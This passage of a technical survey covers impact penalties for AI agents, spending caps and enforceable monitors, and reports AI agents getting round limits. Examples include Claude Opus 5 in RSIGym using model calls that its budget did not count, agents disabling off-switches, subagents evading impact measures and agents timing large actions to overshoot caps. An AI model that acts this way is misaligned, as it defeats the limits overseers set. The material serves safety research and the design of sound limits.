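AUP's advantage over relative reachability seems to come from its baseline and from penalizing gains. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with those two changes. AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough in the crate test. The test worlds were very small, with five possible actions and at most 20 steps per run.

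### Results in a larger world

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for tasks such as building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Damage to green cells doesn't affect its reward, but the researchers count it as a side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, calls side effects "a large and unsolved problem".

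The table compares AUP with the same training method without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without it | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, often with little or no loss of reward. But even in the task where it worked best, more than a quarter of the side effects remained. These figures are averages, so they don't show how much damage the worst run did. The researchers tested the agents in the same worlds the agents had trained in, and side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds.

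A cruder penalty for every changed cell led to less damage than AUP in two of the tasks. However, the agent also earned less reward under it, and usually none when new cells appeared at random. AUP only lightly penalizes changes that are easy to reverse, such as moving a crate, so the agent is freer to work.

The penalty's weight had to be low. In the main tests, it rose gradually to 0.1 during training. An agent trained with a final weight of 0.5 was more cautious, and agents trained with higher weights stopped moving entirely.

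### The most impact an agent will pay for

An agent that plans ahead predicts the impact penalty before it acts, as in a check-before rule, but no software refuses an action because its impact is too high. The agent accepts any impact that adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

The SafeLife agents learned from penalties they received after acting, rather than calculating them in advance, so they could still cause serious damage during training. Once training ends, the penalty affects such an agent only through the habits it has already produced.

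For an ideal planner, a penalty does imply a limit. Suppose the total task reward always lies between 0 and *R*, and doing nothing has no impact. Let *U* be the reward from the plan the agent chooses and *I* its total impact. The agent could have done nothing and scored at least 0, so an agent that maximises its score will choose a plan only if

$$U - \lambda I \ge 0 .$$

Since *U* is at most *R*, it follows that

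$$I \le \frac{U}{\lambda} \le \frac{R}{\lambda} .$$

If the task is worth at most 100 points and each unit of impact subtracts 10, total impact can't exceed 10 units. Usually it will be much lower. If one plan earns 100 points with an impact of 9 and another earns 95 with an impact of 1, the agent chooses the second because it leaves 85 points instead of 10.

The bound explains a result from the AUP gridworlds. The agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal, which also ended the run. After that, it could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the scaled impact of finishing was exactly 1. Finishing therefore stayed within the bound only if 1/λ was at least 1. Turner and colleagues found that when λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

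If outcomes are uncertain, the bound applies to the average impact. A plan with a 1 percent chance of an impact of 1,000 has an average impact of 10, so the agent in the example might choose it. Discounting weakens the bound further. With the discount factor of 0.996 per step used in the AUP gridworlds, an impact of 500 that occurs 1,000 steps later counts as about 9. The bound also applies to each agent separately, so 1,000 such agents could have a combined impact of 10,000.

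### When the bound fails

If the reward has no maximum, the impact has no maximum either. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every widget it makes, and each widget has an impact of 0.01. With a penalty weight of 10, the penalty is 0.1 points per widget, which leaves the agent a net gain of 0.9. It will make as many widgets as it can, and a million of them would have an impact of 10,000.

The bound also depends on the agent's predictions. If the agent predicts that an action will have an impact of 1 when the true impact is 100, it expects a 10-point penalty and may go ahead for a reward of 20. The later penalty of 1,000 points doesn't undo the damage. Reserving too little money for a model call creates the same problem, except that a model call often has a known maximum cost.

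An agent that plans perfectly can still cause harm if its penalty measures impact wrongly. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. If one process releases 3 kilograms of oxygen and another releases 1 kilogram of poison, the penalty favours the poison. Increasing the penalty's weight strengthens this preference until the plant shuts down.

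Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If an agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing leads to a crash, yet the stepwise inaction baseline gives the crash a penalty of zero. Krakovna and colleagues add that the agent would also receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the baseline already includes the crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that these methods use the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent performs. A bound on impact is therefore useful only if the baseline is safe.

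### A budget measured in paperclips

Turner's first version of AUP, from 2018, had an explicit impact budget. Its unit was the impact of a small reference action, such as using a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The designer would allow the agent *N* of these units. With *u* as the size of one unit, the agent's score was

$$U - \frac{I}{N u},$$

where the task reward *U* was always between 0 and 1. A plan that used more than the whole budget would score below zero, so the agent would do better to stay idle. This is the bound from above with *R* = 1 and λ = 1/(*Nu*), which makes *R*/λ equal to *N* units. The budget is easier to interpret than a bare weight, because a designer can picture the impact of a hundred paperclips more easily than a weight of 0.67.

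Suppose the unit is 0.5 and *N* is 1. An agent earns 1 point for painting a floor, and has four auxiliary goals: a painted floor, an unpainted floor, being inside a closet and being outside it. Painting makes one of the four goals impossible, which is an impact of 0.25. That uses half the budget and leaves a score of 0.5. If the agent enters the closet through a one-way door, it can no longer paint the floor or be outside. This uses the whole budget and earns nothing, so the score is −1. The agent therefore paints the floor and then does nothing.

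This version also added the impact of the agent's past actions to the predicted impact of each new plan. Otherwise the agent could have retried a failing action forever, because each attempt would have fit within the impact budget on its own. An agent that has used 90 percent of its budget therefore acts only if it expects the rest of its plan to fit in the remaining 10 percent.

This is close to a check-before rule, but the agent does the checking itself. If it predicts badly or doesn't choose the best-scoring plan, no separate program stops it. The tally also resets to zero after a long period, such as 100 years, so an agent might arrange for an impact to occur after the reset.

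An agent could try to enlarge its budget by increasing the reference action's impact, which served as the budget's unit. Turner's design therefore used the smallest nonzero unit measured so far and subtracted 1.01 points, more than any plan could earn, for any action that the agent expected to increase the unit. The 2019 version replaced the budget with a weight, although designers could still scale the penalty by the impact of a mild action.

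### Finding the right weight

Designers don't know how much impact a task needs, so they have to search for a penalty weight. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that a single reduction might take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

Smaller steps don't always help. Suppose an agent has a safe plan that earns 30 points with an impact of 5, and a dangerous plan that earns 100 points with an impact of 10:

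| Weight | Score for doing nothing | Score for the safe plan | Score for the dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | −30 | −20 |
| 8 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The agent does nothing at weights above 10 and chooses the dangerous plan at every weight below 10. No weight leads it to choose the safe plan, but a cap of 5 on impact would.

The search is easier if the measure gives dangerous plans a much larger impact. If the dangerous plan had an impact of 50, the agent would choose the safe plan at any weight between about 1.6 and 6. A designer who halved the weight each time would be sure to land in this range before the agent switched to the dangerous plan. Choosing a good measure matters more than tuning the weight precisely, though the designer still has to know that the measure is good.

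Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty can sometimes produce the same behaviour as a limit, if the designer finds exactly the right weight. Constrained reinforcement learning sets the limit directly, so the designer doesn't have to find a matching weight.

### Small steps and delayed effects

An impact penalty adds up across actions, so it still counts a large impact that an agent divides into many small ones. If the world stays still when the agent does nothing, the sum of the step-by-step changes in ability can't be smaller than the overall change. By contrast, a rule that banned only individual actions with an impact above 1 would let the agent take 1,000 actions with an impact of 0.9 each.

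However, the 2019 version of AUP divides each change by the agent's current ability, so gradual gains incur a smaller total penalty. Suppose an agent increases its measured ability from 1 to 100. Doing so in a single step has a scaled impact of 99. At 1 percent per step, it takes about 463 steps with a scaled impact of 0.01 each, for a total of about 4.6. Dividing by a fixed unit would avoid this.

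Impact penalties can also miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the stepwise inaction baseline already includes the fall by the time the vase falls, so the agent is never penalized for it. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Waiting at the first step makes almost no difference, because the agent can still disable the switch at the second. With a discount factor of 0.996 and a single auxiliary goal of staying on, the unscaled penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1, when it should be 250.

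The usual remedy is to simulate two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at one later time, while Krakovna and colleagues average over all later times and give distant ones less weight. Both approaches need a model of the world and can misjudge actions that need a follow-up. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, where the simulated agent can't prepare to land.

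### When an agent should undo its actions

Putting a rescued vase back on the belt is harmful, but undoing an action can also prevent harm. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind could knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. With stepwise inaction and simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it.

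The plain inaction baseline would encourage the agent to close the door, but also to put the rescued vase back on the belt. To tell the two cases apart, an agent has to know which changes are the purpose of the task and which are only steps towards it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards the agent for preserving its ability to do possible future tasks. It also rewards the agent while the current task remains complete, so an agent that broke the rescued vase would lose reward. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist shutdown. They add that many tasks have no clear finished state, and they consider the problem unsolved.

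### Unpredictable worlds and second agents

In a chaotic world, almost any action changes the future. A robot that moves across a room might alter the weather weeks later. An agent that could predict this would incur a penalty for every movement and might choose to do nothing. Lowering the penalty's weight would let it move, but would also reduce the penalty for serious damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures. The robot changes which storms occur but probably not how likely storms are, so its penalty would be small.

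An agent could also build a second agent to act for it. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that this completely undermines every impact measure that uses the stepwise inaction baseline. Once built, the second agent acts whether or not the first one does anything, so the baseline includes its later actions. It can also act in ways that keep the first agent's measured impact low. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* applies the argument to AUP.

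Under the plain inaction baseline, the agent does nothing and so never builds the second agent, which means the second agent's effects still count. AUP may still miss most of them because it measures the first agent's own abilities, and the new power belongs to the second. This makes AUP more vulnerable than relative reachability. AUP did better in the gridworld tests, but none of those tests gave the agent a way to build another agent.

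### Recent work

Some recent systems still use these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the results of its actions and compares them with the results of doing nothing for one step. The penalty applies only to harmful changes, not to useful side effects. In the earlier gridworlds, though, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off-switch.

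*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, mentions reachability penalties as background. It instead tests training models on examples of bad tool calls as well as good ones, which brought no improvement over training on the good ones alone.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP and replaces its fixed weight with one that is adjusted as the agent works. The adjustments use conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that use past errors to control how often new ones occur. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which earlier versions of AUP did not, but it doesn't limit how much damage each outcome does. If the permitted rate were 1 percent, an agent that made 10,000 decisions could still cause about 100 bad outcomes, any of which could be catastrophic.

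## Do people and AI agents exploit the gap?

The worst-case bounds for charge-after limits assume that an agent spends as much as the rules allow. Whether real agents come close to those bounds depends on why they overspend. Some overspend by accident, for example when a program gets stuck or a call costs more than expected. Others ignore the limit and overspend whenever that gets more of their task done. An adversary works out how the limit operates and looks for a way past it.

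The likely size of an overshoot depends on its cause. When the overshoot is accidental, the limit falls at an arbitrary point in a series of charges, so the average overshoot from renewal theory is a reasonable guide. An agent that chooses the order of its charges can overshoot by much more.

Most recorded cases look like accidents. Retry loops are the most common cause in Khan's catalogue, and none of the main causes involves an agent trying to get around its budget. Churchill describes an accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill while stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved.

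### Why an optimiser would save its largest action for last

Suppose an agent has a cap of 10 units. It can take one large action that uses 8 units and any number of small actions that use 1 unit each. The software adds each action's units to a tally after the action finishes, and starts the next action whenever the tally is below 10.

If the agent takes the large action first, the tally rises to 8. Two small actions bring it to 10, and the agent has to stop. If the agent takes nine small actions first, the tally is 9, so the software still lets the large action start, which brings the total to 17.

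| Small actions before the large one | Total under charge-after | Total if the software reserves first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 10, without the large action |
| 6 | 14 | 10, without the large action |
| 9 | 17 | 10, without the large action |

An agent that pays no attention to timing might take the large action after anywhere from zero to nine small ones. If each number is equally likely, the average total is 12.8. Choosing the best moment raises the overshoot to 7, from an average of 2.8.

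Reservations reverse the incentive. An agent can no longer reserve the 8 units for a large action after taking three small ones, so it has to take the large action early if it takes it at all.

An agent can exploit the gap without wanting to break the limit. If its score rises with the amount of work it does, and each unit of budget it uses produces one unit of work, a total of 17 earns a higher score than a total of 10. The agent must also know the running total, be able to predict how much of the budget each action will use, and be free to choose the order of its actions. Many systems tell agents how much budget remains so that they can plan, and the same information would help an agent time a large action.

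An expensive final action doesn't prove intent, though. Coding agents' steps tend to cost more as the conversation grows, so the last step before the cap is often expensive anyway.

### Repeating the overshoot every period

If the software resets the tally to zero each day, the agent can repeat the plan. Over 30 days it spends 30 × 17 = 510 units, instead of the 300 that the daily cap seems to allow.

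Carrying the debt forward removes nearly all of this gain. The agent still spends 17 units on the first day, but it starts the second with a tally of 7. Two small actions raise the tally to 9, and the large action raises it to 17. The agent has therefore spent 10 units that day and again carries a debt of 7. Over 30 days it spends 17 + 29 × 10 = 307 units, so good timing gains it 7 units instead of 210.

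Debt works only if the agent has to repay it. If the agent can start a new session with a full cap instead, it avoids the debt and can gain another 7 units each time.

### How people respond to thresholds

Tax records are good evidence of how people behave around a threshold. In economics, a *notch* is a point where a small rise in income causes a jump in the total tax bill. Suppose the tax rate is 5 percent for incomes up to 100,000 rupees, and anyone who earns more pays 10 percent on their whole income. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, but someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 90,900. Earning between 100,000 and about 105,600 makes little sense, because the person would keep more by earning 100,000.

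*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studies notches like this in Pakistan's income tax. Its later version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, describes an unusually large number of taxpayers just below a notch, which economists call bunching, and a shortage just above it.

The bunching was large and sharp, but most taxpayers in the range where earning less would leave them better off stayed there. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, obstacles that keep people from making the choice that pays best. They also estimate that taxpayers' underlying sensitivity to tax rates was modest. The notch produced a strong response because the incentive was extreme, so a sharp threshold can change behaviour even among people who respond little to ordinary taxes.

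An agent exploiting a charge-after cap stops just short of the cap and then takes a large action that exceeds it. The tax results support the first step, because taxpayers who bunch notice a threshold and steer towards it. But those taxpayers stay below the threshold, and the results don't show anyone saving a large action for last.

### Models just under a compute threshold

Compute thresholds resemble tax notches more than spend caps, because a developer gains by staying below them. A company planning to train a model with 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could cut the training run by a tenth and avoid the EU's presumption that the model is among the most capable.

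*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that some techniques raise a model's capabilities while saving training compute, which might let developers avoid the extra duties that apply above a compute threshold. This is a legal argument about what companies could do, and it includes no measurements of what they have done.

Many developers have crossed the line anyway. The same paper put the number of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at around 20, and the research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed ones. These counts don't show whether models bunch just below the threshold. To find out, someone would have to compare the number of models just under it with the number just over it, and there appears to be no public data for that comparison.

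Such a comparison would also be difficult because outsiders usually have to estimate training compute. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model listed at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might have used anything from 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Errors that large would hide bunching in a narrow band. Bunching is much easier to see in tax data, because tax authorities have exact declared incomes for large numbers of people.

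### Do agents keep track of their budgets?

An agent can time a large action well only if it keeps track of its budget, and current agents often don't. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave ten models jobs such as labelling millions of product listings. Each run had a budget of 5 million tokens, far too few to process every item with the model itself, so the agent had to build a method that used fewer tokens. It could check its remaining budget at any time, and it was told that the software would end the run at the limit.

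The software stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of samples one call at a time and soon used up the budget. This looks accidental, because an agent planning to exploit the last few calls would presumably have saved its answers first.

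Overspending could still have raised the agents' scores. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but without the cutoff. On a task that involved detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on another task. Agents that learned to get past the limit would therefore sometimes score much higher, so training might reward them for it.

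Forecasting errors explain some overspending. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, all five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, in all four environments. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping each run when the model first declared its task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

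Other agents spend much less than their cap allows. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents working on long research projects each spent less than half of their API budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent trying to spend its full budget, let alone exceed it, would have kept working.

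### What training teaches agents about limits

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues tested whether training can teach agents to keep to a budget (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, 2026). They used two small Qwen models on tasks such as handling a user's requests across several simulated apps. At every turn, the agent saw its total budget and how much remained. Before this training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half its runs. Training that rewarded only task success helped somewhat, but agents still often exceeded their budgets.

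The next step was to make the reward depend on the budget. Three of the scoring rules they compared give quite different incentives:

| Outcome | No reward if over budget | Score of −1 if over budget | Penalty that grows with the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success at 1.5 times the budget | 0 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Success at twice the budget | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
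| Success at ten times the budget | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

Under the last rule, an agent that is about to fail within its budget does better to overspend if that lets it succeed. Spending beyond twice the budget also adds no further penalty. An impact penalty with too low a weight has the same weakness.

The results fit these incentives. Agents trained with the growing penalty succeeded within budget least often, averaging 14 percentage points behind the best method at each budget. The average gap was 3.3 points for the rule that withholds the reward and 6 points for the rule that gives −1. The −1 rule generally produced the fewest overspent runs, perhaps because it made agents give up near the limit.

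Both rules treat a small excess the same as a large one. In theory, an agent that has just crossed the limit has no reason to stop, but the overruns were fairly small.

Enforcing a limit during training doesn't necessarily teach an agent to respect it. In one version, the software ended each training run before any action that would exceed the budget, so the agent never experienced overspending and got no direct lesson in avoiding it. That agent averaged 7.6 points behind the best method, more than twice the gap for agents that could overspend in training but earned nothing when they did.

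The unit of the limit also affects what agents do. When Lamb and colleagues limited the number of steps, agents learned to pack more into each one. Under a limit of 10 steps, three of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 API calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 under a limit of 32. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per step. The instructions encouraged this grouping, so the agents weren't exploiting a loophole. Still, a cap on steps can make the largest step bigger, which increases the possible overshoot in dollars.

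An agent can also exploit a limit on average spending. Suppose half of its tasks have a budget of 10 units and half have a budget of 30, and training requires only that average spending stay within the average budget of 20. An agent that spends 18 on every task meets this requirement but exceeds every small budget by 8. Lamb and colleagues avoided this in two of their methods by setting a separate target for each budget size.

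No method kept agents within budget every time, and the paper concludes that a "strict deployment budget therefore still requires a cutoff". The experiments used small models from one family in simulated environments, and most comparisons rest on a single training run, so the ranking of the methods could change.

None of these studies shows a model learning to save its largest action for just before a cutoff. They measured whether agents finished within budget or predicted their costs well, not how they ordered their actions. A direct test would let agents choose the order, apply charge-after in half the runs and reservations in the other half, and tell the agents which rule applies. If large actions came later under charge-after than under reservations, the rule would be the likely cause.

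### An agent that spent outside its budget

In the clearest case of an agent deliberately getting around a budget, the agent exploited a gap in what the budget counted. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which AI agents try to improve another AI model. The agents pay for services such as training and testing from a budget, usually $500. The services check the remaining budget before each call and record the cost afterwards.

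In one run, Claude Opus 5 found a way to call models that the budget did not cover. It checked its balance before and after these calls and saw no change. It then made 15 successful requests, which would have cost about 6 cents at list prices, before a separate monitoring agent reported it and the researchers stopped the run.

Opus 5 had spent little of its $500, so it wasn't short of money. The calls gave it access to models that the experiment did not permit, which may be why it made them. Reserving money before each call would not have helped, because these calls never reached the software that tracked spending. The amount spent this way was tiny, but the possible overshoot through such a channel is unlimited.

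This was one of about 40 runs, and ordinary spending in the others gives little sign that agents push against their limits. Across the main experiments, the six models used between 6.5 and 83.3 percent of their total allowance.

Companies have reported similar disregard for limits that don't involve money. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents involving Claude and identified a recurring problem it calls recklessness, "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". It says it described milder forms in earlier system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. An agent with this tendency might also ignore a spending limit that stood in the way of its task, but Anthropic's account doesn't include a test of that.

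Agents also go beyond their instructions in harmless-looking ways. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a study in which agents took unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1 percent. Each one adds a charge the user didn't plan for, even if the agent isn't trying to get around the limit.

### When a check goes out of date

A check can also fail because something changes between the check and the agent's action. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. An agent might see that a meeting room is free, spend two seconds deciding, and book it after someone else has taken it. An attacker can cause the change on purpose, for example by replacing a file after the agent has inspected it.

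Spending checks without reservations have the same flaw, which is how Khan's unlocked counter failed without any attacker.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied these flaws in agents that handle banking, travel, messages and office work. They examined 66 tasks and judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between two of the agent's steps. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

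- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25 percent of the vulnerable reference sequences, and 14 percent of those the agent planned itself.
- Combining two tool calls into one cut the average time between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent. If each task ran once, that is about five tasks instead of eight, so the improvement is small and could partly be chance. The experiment measured vulnerabilities, not attacks by the agents.

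Shortening the delay reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, whereas a reservation closes the gap completely. If a group of agents sends 100 requests a second, about 170 can arrive during a 1.7-second gap and about 7 during a 0.07-second gap. If each request costs $2, those seven could still add $14 to a total that the check had approved.

Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions, and only two dealt mainly with this kind of flaw. Rashidi also describes a real case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Earlier versions could run code from an untrusted project before the user had said whether to trust it. Anthropic has since fixed the problem.

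### Attacks on someone else's budget

An outside attacker may want to waste a victim's money or computing capacity. Such an attacker gains nothing from the agent's work, and so has no reason to stop at a small overshoot. In terms of the earlier bound, the attacker would try to increase the cost of each call, the number of simultaneous calls, and the rate of spending during any reporting lag.

*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources. Its software caps total tokens and limits each task to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds. It also caps the model's output, at about 32,000 tokens for a DeepSeek model. If that output cap applies to each call, 100 calls can produce at most about 3.2 million output tokens, even if an attacker controls everything the agent reads and the token tally is wrong.

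The limits on individual actions would not be enough on their own, because 400 tool calls in a row, at up to 120 seconds each, could take more than 13 hours. The 2,100-second deadline ends the whole task after 35 minutes. The defence also sets aside 10 percent of the token budget for recovering from errors and allows at most three attempts, so an attacker who keeps causing failures can't turn recovery into another endless retry loop.

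## Which designs give a worst-case guarantee?

Agents make mistakes, attackers can mislead them, and training may teach them to overspend, so a cap that usually works may not be enough. A worst-case guarantee has to hold whatever the agent does. Computer scientists have studied for decades which rules software can enforce this way, though mostly to protect data rather than limit spending.

### What a monitor can enforce

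Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems work like this. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair the damage.
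- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules like this safety properties. "This run costs at most $10" is one, as long as charges can't be negative. If the provider gives refunds, a run could reach $11 and later fall to $9, so the rule has to cap the highest total, not the final one.

Some other budget rules fail at least one of these conditions. A rule that spending must average $10 a day in the long run fails the second and third, because an agent can always make up for a week of overspending later. A rule that runs must cost $25 on average fails the first, because nobody can tell from a single run whether the average is too high.

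A monitor can still help by enforcing a stricter rule, such as limiting every run to $25 so that the average can't exceed $25. Schneider points out that the stricter rule may forbid runs the designer would have accepted. In the extreme case, a monitor that stopped every agent immediately would satisfy any spending limit but would also stop those acceptable runs.

The monitor must also observe every relevant step, which it failed to do in RSIGym when an agent found model calls that were not counted against its budget. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor, so an agent must not be able to edit its own tally.

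Several monitors can work side by side, and together they enforce all their rules. A developer can therefore combine a dollar cap with a cap on the number of calls without connecting the two.

### Events that a monitor can see but not stop

A monitor can't always enforce a rule that meets the three conditions. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can't stop time, so it can't keep the wait under the limit. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

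Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built a theory around this problem. They separate events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, and give two examples:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. A monitor can enforce this rule. It can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can block logins.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time, unless the system stops first. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because the violation happens when the clock ticks.

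"Enforceable Security Policies Revisited" proves that a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if three conditions hold. Every violation must come from an event the monitor could have prevented, software must be able to work out whether a run so far can still comply, and a run with no events must comply. For rules that a finite-state machine can check, software can also decide whether a monitor is possible and, if so, build one. A $10 cap counted in whole cents is one such rule, since it needs only 1,001 states for the amounts within the cap.

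A model call has two events, its start and the arrival of its charge. The customer's software can block the start but can only observe the charge. Suppose the agent has spent $9.90 of its $10, as in the opening example, and the next call could cost 5 cents or $1.40. If the monitor lets the call start, it can't prevent a $1.40 charge, but if it blocks the call, it may stop a run that would have stayed within the cap. So no monitor can stop every run that would exceed the cap and also allow every run that would not.

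Reserving the maximum charge avoids this problem by allowing a call only if its maximum charge fits under the cap. This sometimes refuses a call that would have fit, but a better monitor couldn't avoid that without knowing more about the charge. If the reservation equals the highest possible charge, every refused call could have pushed the total over the cap.

If a call has no known maximum charge, the monitor would have to refuse it even when almost all of the budget remains. A cap therefore holds in every run only if the enforcer can stop each action and knows an upper bound on its charge. Zhu and Wang include the same condition in their design for budgets shared among agents. Their system doesn't offer a hard limit if the service receiving a request can't keep the full charge within the amount reserved.

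It also matters who enforces the cap. A customer can usually block only the start of a call, but a provider that runs the model can stop it after any output token, so the largest charge the provider can't prevent may be a fraction of a cent. A customer who sets an output cap is relying on the provider to stop the model this way.

Some charges continue until someone stops them. If a server costs $6 an hour and takes up to five minutes to shut down, it can add up to 50 cents in charges after the shutdown order. With a $10 cap, the monitor has to order the shutdown by the time spending reaches $9.50. The monitor also needs permission to shut down the server, because halting only the agent would leave the server running.

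### Budgets for an agent that adapts

An agent chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones, and it may also use those results to decide how much to spend. The proof for reservations still holds in this case, because it doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choices. Adaptive choices are harder to handle when each charge is partly random. Researchers have worked out this case in detail for privacy budgets, which limit how much a series of analyses can reveal about any one person in a dataset.

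The usual standard is *differential privacy*. Let *x* and *x*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be an analysis that adds random noise to its answer. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in S] + \delta .$$

If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, changing one person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5 percent more likely. The *privacy loss* of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the original and changed datasets. When δ is zero, the size of an analysis's privacy loss can't exceed ε, and it is often smaller.

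Earlier theorems let analysts choose each analysis after seeing previous answers, but only if they fixed the number of analyses and every ε in advance. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, removed that restriction and defined two tools:

- A *privacy filter* has a budget ε<sub>g</sub> and an allowed failure probability δ<sub>g</sub>. Before each analysis, it takes the charges declared so far, including the new one, and returns "continue" or "halt". It is valid if, whatever strategy the analyst uses, the probability that the loss exceeds ε<sub>g</sub> while the filter still returns "continue" is at most δ<sub>g</sub>.
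- A *privacy odometer* has no budget. It reports a running upper bound on the loss. It is valid if, whatever strategy the analyst uses, the probability that the loss ever exceeds the reported bound is at most δ<sub>g</sub>.

A filter is a check-before rule, whereas an odometer is only a gauge and stops nothing.

The simplest version of either tool adds up the declared charges, which Rogers and colleagues prove is valid. With a budget of 1 and charges of 0.01, the filter allows 100 analyses. If every δ is zero, the guarantee holds in every run, for the same reason as with reserved money.

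But adding the maximum charges is often too cautious, because some answers make one dataset look more likely and others make it look less likely, so the losses partly cancel. The advanced composition formula accounts for this cancellation when the analyst fixes all the charges in advance. Rogers and colleagues show that the formula can fail when the analyst chooses charges along the way, but they also found a valid filter that comes within a constant factor of the formula.

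Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, then removed that factor. When each analysis has a δ of zero, their filter halts before an analysis that would make

$$\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta_g)\textstyle\sum_m \varepsilon_m^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\textstyle\sum_m \varepsilon_m^2 > \varepsilon_g ,$$

where ε<sub>m</sub> is the charge for analysis *m* and the sums include the new analysis. With a budget of 1, a failure probability of one in a million and charges of 0.01, this filter allows 349 analyses instead of 100. The analyst can set each charge after seeing earlier answers and still do as well as someone who fixed them all at the start. The price is that the guarantee may now fail with probability δ<sub>g</sub>.

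Simple addition is better for a few large analyses. Two analyses that use 0.5 each fit exactly within a budget of 1, but the formula would rule out even the first.

An odometer can't always give as tight a bound as a filter. Rogers and colleagues demonstrate this with an analyst who uses the same privacy parameter for each query, watches the privacy loss, and stops when it is unusually high. The odometer's bound has to hold at every moment, including the one the analyst picks, while a filter has to protect only one limit, fixed in advance.

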